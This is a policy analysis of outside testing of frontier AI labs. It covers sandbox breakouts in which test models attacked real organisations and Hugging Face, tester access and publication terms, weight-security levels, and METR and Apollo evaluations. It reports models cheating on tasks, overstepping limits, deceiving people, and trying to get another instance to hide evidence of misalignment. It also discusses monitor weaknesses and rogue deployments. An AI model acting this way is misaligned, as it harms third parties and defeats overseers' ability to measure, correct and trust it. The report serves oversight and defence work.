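The open connection went unnoticed for months, partly because so few runs went wrong. Irregular says fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations did, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic found six bad runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. A random sample of 2,000 of those transcripts would have had about an 8% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic had generally relied on automated reviews of a sample of transcripts after the fact.

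Labs therefore have good reason to be selective about who runs their models with the safeguards off. The danger in these cases was to third parties. Anthropic says the tests had no connection to its sensitive systems or customer data, and Irregular has no evidence of a breach at any customer. But these cases give labs little reason to keep outsiders away from logs, since reading transcripts cannot cause a break-in. Another reader might have found the open connection sooner. Labs are also not reliably better at isolation than outside firms, as the break-in at Hugging Face from OpenAI's own test environment showed.

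### Tighter rules for outside testing

Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. It soon restarted the internal ones but kept external tests of unreleased models paused for "several weeks". Reuters reported on 31 August that the external tests had resumed.

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

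- The test runs in a hardened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) whose only outside connection is to the model's API. The tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the real test, the tester has the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.
- The tester confirms that the task is solvable, because agents with impossible tasks tend to look for other routes.
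- The prompt gives the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still works if the connection turns out to be open, whereas a statement that there is no internet access becomes false and may mislead the model.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time, and it ends the run and alerts a person if the model goes out of scope.

Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. They are reasonable, and a containment startup that cannot meet them should probably not be running such tests. But to meet them, a small firm has to build a lot of infrastructure before it can test its first unguarded model.

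In its post of 4 August, OpenAI announced a review of its approach to outside testing but gave no finished rules. The review was to cover how OpenAI identifies high-risk evaluations, how it decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, what isolation and monitoring it expects, when a test must stop, and how partners report incidents. Incident reporting needed attention. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given models internet access in its own test, and on 28 July it detected them acting outside the permitted range. Two of the 19 events involved an OpenAI model. The institute contained the activity within about an hour but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August.

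Irregular went further than either lab asked. It cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). This makes the tests safer but less informative. Real attackers use the internet, as Irregular points out, so a model without it may look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic allows for exceptions when it and the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope, which seems a better long-term answer than a complete ban.

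### Legal exposure and bad publicity

After the Hugging Face attack, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents, The Straits Times reports. With that request and California's lawsuit pending, a cautious lawyer will see an outsider's frank report as another document the other side could use. The tests also carry legal risk, because if a model breaks into a third party's systems from a contractor's machines, the lab and the contractor will have to argue over who is responsible.

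Keeping outsiders away does not make the underlying facts less damaging, and an assessor who finds a problem early may prevent the harm that leads to a lawsuit. When Anthropic contacted the victims of its models, the two organisations it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. A lab in that situation can stay silent or tell the victims itself, and telling them is easier when the evidence is in order. Irregular wants labs and testers to agree in advance on how they will share transcripts after an incident.

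Google's conduct is the clearest sign that concern about publicity also plays a part. Google saw no need to disclose the Gemini break-ins because they had caused no harm, and it held that position for weeks after three competitors had disclosed similar ones. It made sure the affected companies knew, which is the more important duty, but the public and any outside firm designing defences learned of the break-ins from a newspaper.

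Outside firms adjust to their clients' wishes about publicity. Irregular delayed its own account until all the relevant customers had commented. Before publishing a post about its own security failures, METR showed it to several AI companies and made minor wording changes in response. Ordinary courtesy and confidentiality could explain both cases, so these cases are weak evidence that the firms acted out of fear. Still, a firm that depends on labs for access has an incentive not to surprise them.

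### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Staff who deal with outsiders take personal risks. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

On 1 October OpenAI said an internal investigation had confirmed that the three safety researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* notes that OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond that. On 9 October OpenAI's research leaders said they had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the letter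 the researchers had by then published. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns and said the company forgives good-faith mistakes. They gave no details, saying they generally keep employment matters private. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries the full statement.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety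 organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three said in their letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

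Nobody outside can tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information was involved. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee and the company might honestly disagree about whether a document was clean enough to share. It is also possible that the three did something they have not mentioned, or that OpenAI used a minor breach to remove critics. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. So far it has not done so, at least formally, and it included METR in its plans for outside assessment in November.

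Informal sharing is more fragile than a formal agreement. An assessor can request only the records it knows exist, and it often learns of them fastest by talking to employees. An employee might mention a second set of logs or point out that a test looks nothing like the real system. A startup with no agreement depends on these conversations even more.

The dismissals make it riskier for employees to talk to outsiders. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punishes people for such conversations, and even if OpenAI is right, employees who know only its public statements cannot tell what they are allowed to share. They may lose their jobs for sharing too much but lose nothing by sharing too little, so the safe choice is to say nothing or send every question to the lawyers. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that they could be next. OpenAI replied that many of its researchers already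 work productively with outside safety organisations. People who have become afraid to talk are unlikely to say so, and nobody has measured the effect.

In an earlier case, The Information reported in 2024 that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on its safety team, over alleged leaks. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* said it was unclear what the two had leaked.

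### What security and contracts can solve

Better security can remove most of the risk of theft and of tests spilling onto the internet. An outsider who works on the lab's machines has no key to leave on a personal server. If a name used in a test matches a real one, a properly sealed sandbox keeps the test from reaching the real one. Some risk remains, as it does with the lab's own employees.

Contracts are better suited to protecting trade secrets and customer privacy, because the lab can specify what the outsider may see, keep and publish. A contract can also settle who pays if a test harms a third party. It could protect informal sharing by naming the employees who may talk to the assessor and the subjects they may discuss, giving a person in Korbak's position written permission. Contracts can only partly solve the problem of staff time. A fee can cover the hours, but few people know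 a lab's systems well enough to explain them, and the lab wants those people for other work.

Neither remedy does much to reduce legal exposure or bad publicity. A confidentiality agreement between a lab and an assessor does not bind an attorney general. Accurate findings can bring bad publicity, and keeping them secret by contract defeats much of the purpose of an outside review. A lab will accept these risks if it values the findings enough, or if a law or an important customer requires it to.

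## What can be done without access to a frontier model?

A lab takes few of these risks when an outside firm works on the chips, buildings and networks that hold AI models instead of on the models themselves. A firm can also build test environments, monitor publicly sold agents, write standards, and study open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. It can start all of this without a lab's permission, but it will later have difficulty fitting its work to a lab's own systems or persuading a lab to use it.

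### RAND's five security levels

Outside work on protecting weights often uses a scale from RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels (SLs) according to which attackers a system could probably withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
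|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, a log of who uses sensitive material |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory external security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and malicious insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, attacks by an elite external test team |
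| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

Outsiders, including Dan Lahav of the startup Pattern Labs (now Irregular), wrote the scale. But they relied heavily on insiders. Fourteen of the 32 experts RAND interviewed were senior staff at frontier AI companies.

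The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The SL4 and SL5 measures are therefore informed guesses, and RAND describes the whole scale as a starting point for security teams, not a standard to comply with.

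It is hard for an outsider to find out which security level a lab has reached. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-leader of a group working towards SL5 said that labs' levels were not public and that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, though the speaker expected this practice to decline. RAND lists keeping weights off such devices as an SL2 measure, so by that account some labs had not fully reached the second of the five levels.

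The scale covers only weight theft. A lab could score well on it and still lose control of its agents, because an agent can do harm without copying any weights, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

### Work towards SL5

In 2024 RAND thought that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025 as a project inside a nonprofit, aims to let American labs switch on SL5 within three to six months of choosing to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The institute thought that, unless somebody intervened, labs would probably not reach SL5 before AI had automated much of AI research.

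*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the task force's first draft standard, published in March. It focuses on measures that take years to arrange, with 2028 or 2029 as the target. Under its design, a lab does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay within that network in "weight enclaves", each of which occupies a single facility and runs only code that the lab has tested and signed. AI agents that run research experiments work outside the enclaves, in confined environments.

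The last line of defence is a physical cap on how fast data can leave an enclave. A model's weights are much larger than its answers, so a low enough cap lets the answers out but makes stealing the weights impractically slow. If the weights take up *S* bytes and the cap is *r* bytes a second, copying them out takes at least *S*/*r* seconds.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the lab wants a theft to take at least a year, or about 31.5 million seconds. The cap is then about 63,000 bytes a second. At four bytes per token, that is nearly 16,000 tokens a second, enough for about 300 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. A lab with thousands of agents would hit the cap immediately. If it settled for a month instead of a year, it could run nearly 4,000 agents, but it would have to detect a theft in progress much sooner.

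RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them very useful and nearly free, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate work. The example suggests that both views could be right, but for different labs. A lab can also send less data out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning text before its answers leave the enclave. That would save a lot of capacity, but a monitor that reads the chain of thought would then have to run inside the enclave, where the rules on software are strictest. An outside firm would find it harder to get its monitor in.

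This is the clearest example of outside work held up by missing information. The draft leaves the caps unset because they depend on the size of the model and on the attackers the lab has in mind. An outsider can derive the formula but does not know *S* or how much output the lab's work requires. Thiergart and colleagues attribute their open questions in general to conflicting expert views or limited access to information, but do not say which applies to the caps. They may also have meant each lab to choose its own. The project published no number for the caps, even though the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic both contributed to it.

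The draft meets the test for peripheral work today, since it describes an option for later years and removing it would change little about how labs now contain their systems. That would change if a lab built an enclave to its design. The design would still need additions, because the draft lists misaligned models as a threat but has no measures specifically for them yet. Its isolated network would still help, because a misaligned agent would have no route to the internet if the isolation held.

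### Chips and data centres

Hardware firms have perhaps the best route to a lab that does not want to share anything, because they can go through the chip maker. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to control their own memory, so that the host computer cannot read the model's weights. They also want the chips to encrypt the data they send one another and to detect physical tampering, perhaps erasing their secrets when someone opens them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not fully meet these requirements, because their memory isolation depends on the server's main processor and commercial security claims exclude physical attacks.

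A startup can work on all of this with chips it has bought. It can check whether the memory isolation keeps the host computer out and whether the chip refuses unsigned firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip). Under the draft, labs would make the same checks on a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, and an outside firm could sell this as a service. A lab would get any improvement when it bought the next generation of chips. But hardware features take years to develop, so the startup has to persuade the chip maker early, and a small company has little influence over a large chip maker's plans.

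The work gets harder for outsiders as it moves from the chip to the programs running on it. Operations that are harmless one at a time might leak data in combination. To rule that out, somebody has to check the code the lab uses to train and run its models. An outside firm can develop the checking tool on public code, but the lab would have to apply it to its own.

Outside firms can likewise do some data-centre security work, but not all of it. *SecurityWeek*'s account of an analysis by Lava Labs describes attack scenarios and defences specific to AI data centres, and concludes that these centres should not be based on the design of ordinary ones. It also reports that a shortage of AI chips pushes some operators towards chips with weaker isolation. This kind of analysis requires no access to a model, and its natural customers include the companies that build and run data centres for the labs.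 Monitoring is harder. Techniques that work on an office network may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI data centre, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, and shutting machines down to contain an attack wastes expensive computing time. A firm without a large cluster can design a monitor for these conditions but cannot test it at full load.

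Some of the work is beyond any startup. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was also the lead author of RAND's report on weights, estimates that a full-scale SL5 data centre would cost tens of billions of dollars. He wants intelligence agencies to test the defences with methods that commercial testers cannot replicate, and he notes that the US government has not shared some of its anti-tamper technology. He would start with small pilot facilities that run finished models but do not train them, which would give outside firms somewhere to try individual components.

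Protecting a lab's research secrets depends even more on inside knowledge. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five levels of protection for the techniques and know-how that make models better. An outsider knows roughly what needs guarding when the target is weights, because weights are files, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some could be explained in a brief conversation. An outside firm could not list them without the lab's help.

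### Test environments and public agents

A secure evaluation environment is a sealed set of computers on which a model can safely attempt something dangerous. An outside firm such as Irregular can build the practice network, the isolation and the scoring without a frontier model, and try out the test on a model that anyone can download. A lab can then use the environment by running its own model there or by copying the design onto its own machines.

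Rehearsals with a weaker model can give false confidence. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind closed models. An environment that contains GLM-5.3 might not contain a lab's newest model. But many faults do not depend on the model's ability. Any model could have used the open internet connection in Irregular's tests, and a direct check of the network could have found it before anyone ran a frontier model there.

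Firms that monitor publicly available agents have an advantage over those that test unreleased ones, because their customers can give them logs of real work. Apollo can develop its monitoring software for coding agents from records of what the agents did, what permissions they had and what went wrong. The agents are doing real tasks, so evaluation awareness is less of a problem. But developers hide the raw chain of thought of some models from customers, so an outside firm's monitor has to rely mainly on those models' actions, while the lab's own monitor can also use their reasoning. If a lab wanted the product for its internal agents, the firm or the lab would probably have to retune it on the lab's logs.

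### Standards

A firm without access to a lab can still help write the rules that the lab follows. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as an overlay, a list of additions and changes to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US government's standards institute. Organisations that already use the catalogue can see what they would have to do differently, which makes the draft easier to adopt. The chief executives of several security startups, including Tinfoil and Lucid Computing, are among the draft's acknowledged contributors.

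Outside groups can already present their work to government. The task force presented its overlay at a NIST workshop in July, alongside RAND's work on a standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). That month NIST also published a draft of Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). The draft analyses threats and security gaps in AI data centres and makes basic recommendations, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) by the law firm Wiley.

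NIST's guidance does not bind private labs by itself. A standard changes what a lab does if a law, a government contract or a large customer requires it, or if the lab chooses to follow it. Nevo thinks that competition discourages labs from following standards voluntarily, because a lab that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not is at a disadvantage. A common standard could reduce that disadvantage, but only if the rivals adopt it too. Writing standards is also slow and mostly unpaid, so it suits a nonprofit or a well-funded company better than a startup with a year of funding left.

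### How far do results on open-weight models carry over?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it without a contract. That access suits control research, which requires realistic tasks, safeguards to test, and a capable model that researchers can make misbehave. Researchers can assemble all of these outside a lab.

The usual objection to open-weight models is how far they lag behind closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

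A four-month lag sounds smaller than an 8-point gap, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 came out more than eight months apart, but the two figures measure different things. The lag is how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open-weight model, and the gap is how far ahead they have since moved. For example, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, had come out five months earlier. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4. The gap in points is the better guide for someone who wants to apply a result to today's frontier models.

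The true gap may be larger than Epoch's four months. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its data are too imperfect to justify doubling Epoch's figure, partly because some private testers ran the open-weight models through outside hosting companies that may have degraded them. Still, four months is probably too low for unfamiliar tasks. Epoch's figure also excludes models the labs have not released, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

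Comparisons between monitors should carry over to frontier models better than catch rates do. If one monitor design beats another on open-weight models from several developers and of varying ability, it will probably beat it on a frontier model too. But a monitor's catching 90% of an open-weight model's sabotage is weak evidence of how much it would catch from a stronger model. Researchers could test older and newer open-weight models and extend the trend. However, the index rises by only about 9 points from DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version (142.2) to Kimi K2.6, so they would have to extrapolate across a range almost as wide as the one they had tested. An abrupt change, such as a model becoming able to recognise the monitor's test cases, could easily fall in the untested range.

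Even if the lag fell to zero, an outside firm would not know how a lab uses its models. The July attack depended on broken tasks, failed isolation and filters that OpenAI had switched off, and nobody could have learned about these by studying an equally capable model. The lab's monitoring matters as much, since two labs with equally capable models may differ greatly in what their staff would notice. A lab's training fixes may also have taught its model to hide its reasons, which an open-weight model with the same score may not do.

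An outside firm can use open-weight models to find out which safeguards are worth trying, then give a lab a working method and the code to test it. The lab has to repeat the test on its own model, with its own tools and permissions. If the lab never runs the test or keeps the result private, the firm will not know whether the method works on the lab's model, where it matters most. Firms that protect customers running open-weight agents do not have this problem, because they can study the same model their customers use.

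### Outside work that labs have adopted

Labs rarely publish the details of their security, so outsiders can see only some of what they adopt. The test environments that Irregular built for several frontier labs are the most substantial known case. Whether this work is peripheral depends on what a lab would have done instead. A large lab could build its own environments, and OpenAI was running its own cyber tests in July. But the work was more than peripheral, because the environments did affect containment, partly through their failure. After the break-ins, Anthropic tightened its rules on isolation and monitoring for such tests, including those it runs itself.

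Google DeepMind's use of RAND's scale is a weaker case. According to Nevo, the lab planned to raise security to SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. This put an outside scale into a frontier lab's safety commitments, where other people could hold the lab to it. Nevo was criticizing the plan, because SL2 is not meant to stop cybercrime groups or insiders. SL2 also consists mostly of established good practice, much of which a company like Google would probably have followed without RAND. The scale changed how the lab described its security, but there is little sign that it changed how the lab contained its models, so on this evidence RAND's work was peripheral. A commitment to SL4 would be different, because the measures are costly and few companies would take them unprompted.

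OpenAI also changed its retraining tests on gpt-oss after outsiders reviewed the method. Their advice may have made the decision to release the model safer, but it was peripheral in the sense used here, because gpt-oss was not OpenAI's most capable system and the company was about to release its weights. The advice would matter more if OpenAI now uses the improved procedure on models whose weights it keeps private.

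## What access have outside testers had before a model's release?

Most outside testing of a lab's models happens in the last days or weeks before a release. It began with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, was still rare in early 2024, and has been regular at OpenAI since late 2024. By mid-2026, some testers could read a model's raw chain of thought and use a version with its safeguards removed. But they often had little time, and OpenAI's usual terms let it veto what they published about an unreleased model.

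### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, then a project of the Alignment Research Center called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. It seems to have had no special access for about a year afterwards, though many people in AI safety assumed that it did. In early 2024 the labs were hardly using outside evaluators. Google was a partial exception, since it let outside groups query a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks and turn down the safety filters. Anthropic said that working with METR had required a lot of scientific and engineering support on its side. The amount of support needed should fall with practice.

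The record is much fuller from August 2024. Apollo Research lists 16 assessments up to July 2026: three in 2024, seven in 2025 and six in 2026. Twelve covered OpenAI's models, three Anthropic's and one Meta's, with none listed for Google or xAI. Apollo dates each assessment by the system card, the document in which a lab describes a model and its safety tests, and the card can come out after the model does. For example, the GPT-5.6 card is dated 9 July, but OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol to selected organisations on 26 June.

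In 2025 Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, tested how well OpenAI's o3 could evade detection, attack a simulated network and exploit software flaws. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given its assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. Irregular also tested GPT-5 and published its own assessment after OpenAI reviewed it. Its work for Anthropic, Google and Meta is less well documented, apart from the 2026 tests in which models broke into real organisations.

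SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, publishes more about its access than most testers do. Gray Swan and Haize Labs, two startups that attack models to find holes in their safeguards, publish the least of the testers in the table below. "Unknown" in the table does not mean that they had no access. The table draws on the testers' own reports, OpenAI's survey answers and OpenAI's published terms. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the time allowed for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

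| Tester | Model | Date of test or system card | Time allowed | Depth of access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals (now METR) | GPT-4, Claude 2 | First half of 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Apollo | o1 | December 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Own report, after OpenAI's review |
| METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs | o3 | April 2025 | Two to three weeks for the outside tester with the longest access | Early checkpoints and launch candidates; a helpful-only version for at least one outside tester | OpenAI's approval needed for pre-release results |
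| METR | GPT-5 | August 2025 | Unknown | Early checkpoints | Own report, after OpenAI's review |
| Irregular | GPT-5 | August 2025 | Unknown (it typically gets 48 to 72 hours) | Versions with and without safeguards | Own report, after OpenAI's review |
| Apollo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Less than a week | One snapshot, otherwise unknown | Unknown |
| Apollo | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Unknown | One checkpoint, otherwise unknown | Unknown |
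| SecureBio | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 to 9 April | Two checkpoints with biological filters off but trained refusals intact | Own report |
| Apollo | Muse Spark | May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| SecureBio | GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | Unknown | Several checkpoints, and a version with no filters or trained refusals | Own report |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | Unknown | Final checkpoint, a version without safeguards, raw chain of thought | OpenAI's approval needed |
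| Apollo | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Unknown | Pre-release checkpoints, otherwise unknown | Unknown |
| Gray Swan, Haize Labs | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Time and depth

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 covered six weekdays. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can run existing benchmarks and find obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. Longer tests may delay a release, and a checkpoint that a lab hands over 20 business days early may differ substantially from the model it ships. A lab can reduce that problem by giving testers the later checkpoints too, as OpenAI did with o3.

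Even the deepest model access in the table is black-box access by Charnock and colleagues' definitions, which include access to raw reasoning, earlier checkpoints and helpful-only versions. In its survey answers for o3, OpenAI reported helpful-only access as the highest level it had granted, although the survey also offered fine-tuning and direct access to the model's internals as options.

Charnock and colleagues place "grey-box" access, which includes fine-tuning and log-probabilities, between black-box and white-box access. Log-probabilities show how likely the model thinks each possible next token is. Suppose a model that answers directly has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saying "yes" to a question it should always answer with "no". A tester who can only ask the question would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing a "yes", while one with log-probabilities could read off the 0.1%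 from one query. This helps much less with an agent that takes hundreds of steps, because there are too many possible paths to add up their probabilities. Labs also have reason to be careful about sharing log-probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

Removing a model's safeguards can help testers more than giving them extra time. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block biological questions, but the model was still trained to refuse them. It refused so many tasks in one protein-design set that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest. For the next model, OpenAI also supplied a version without trained refusals. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, that version set a new high score on a test of evading the safety checks on synthetic DNA orders, while the launch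 candidate refused the task outright.

### The right to publish

OpenAI has published sample terms from its contracts with testers. Testers may publish for research purposes, but only after OpenAI approves the text in writing. Results from non-public models are confidential, and these models include unreleased "versions and snapshots". So a tester who found something alarming in an early checkpoint might still need OpenAI's permission to describe it after the finished model launched. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, which helps to explain why so many cells in the table are unknown. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

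SecureBio's published principles are hard to reconcile with a veto. It shows developers its reports in advance so that they can point out confidential business information, but it doesn't let them remove unfavourable findings. It also promises to tell readers if it thinks its access was insufficient. SecureBio may have negotiated better terms than OpenAI's sample terms, or OpenAI may not have used its veto. The difference matters to a startup, because a lab that didn't veto one result might still veto a worse one.

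### What METR could learn about GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with some of the best pre-release access on record. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version without safeguards through an API. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought. It received a guide to setting up the model in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, along with updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR study and information about incidents inside OpenAI.

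METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol made this difficult by cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on what one does with such runs:

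- If cheating counts as failure, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.
- If METR discards the cheating runs, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR considered none of these figures robust. Deeper access would not have helped much, because the problem was in the test tasks and how to score them.

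METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible but depends partly on OpenAI's own figures.

The incident information was more unusual. It included attempts by the model to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. That argument looks weaker now, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two weeks later, and METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in a review that summer. METR's inference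 was reasonable given what OpenAI had told it, but METR could see only incidents that OpenAI had noticed and chosen to share.

METR could not establish whether training was making OpenAI's models better behaved or only better at evading monitoring. It said that it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, and that settling the question requires deep access to internal systems, which a traditional pre-release test does not provide. Apollo, which tested the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found that it said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised them without saying so. Apollo found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models it used for comparison, but that result is less reassuring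 if the model was hiding its suspicions.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

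### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR had already tried an assessment that did not depend on release dates. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed companies instead of individual models and covered the AI agents they were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast capabilities were improving.

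METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with the company on which non-public information could be published. It then wrote the industry-wide report, which the companies had no right to approve. This was an improvement over earlier arrangements, but it did not become the norm. About five weeks later, METR needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR asked whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises that evidence.

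To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and information from the companies about how they used agents. When progress was easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do.

To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public documents, private company reports and its own tests, and scored each for how far the agent overstepped its limits and how much it tried to hide its actions. Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations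 of misalignment, which was sensible because models often recognise tests.

The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The most advanced models needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor that read it was likely to work. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could be defeated. METR also trusted the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

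METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

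METR is unusually frank about the pilot's limits. Any company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR names four participants, but readers cannot know whether others joined and left. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR flagged this only where it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement, and some interesting supporting details were left out without a note. METR also sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

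METR left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. On its own, this is close to ordinary editorial caution. METR also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies, which is a greater loss to readers. They learn that monitoring varied in quality but not which company's was worst, which is what a customer or regulator would most want to know. METR attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships with the companies. One reader commented under the summary that METR needs those relationships more than the companies need the evaluation, which is probably true when evaluation is voluntary.

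### Did outside findings change a release?

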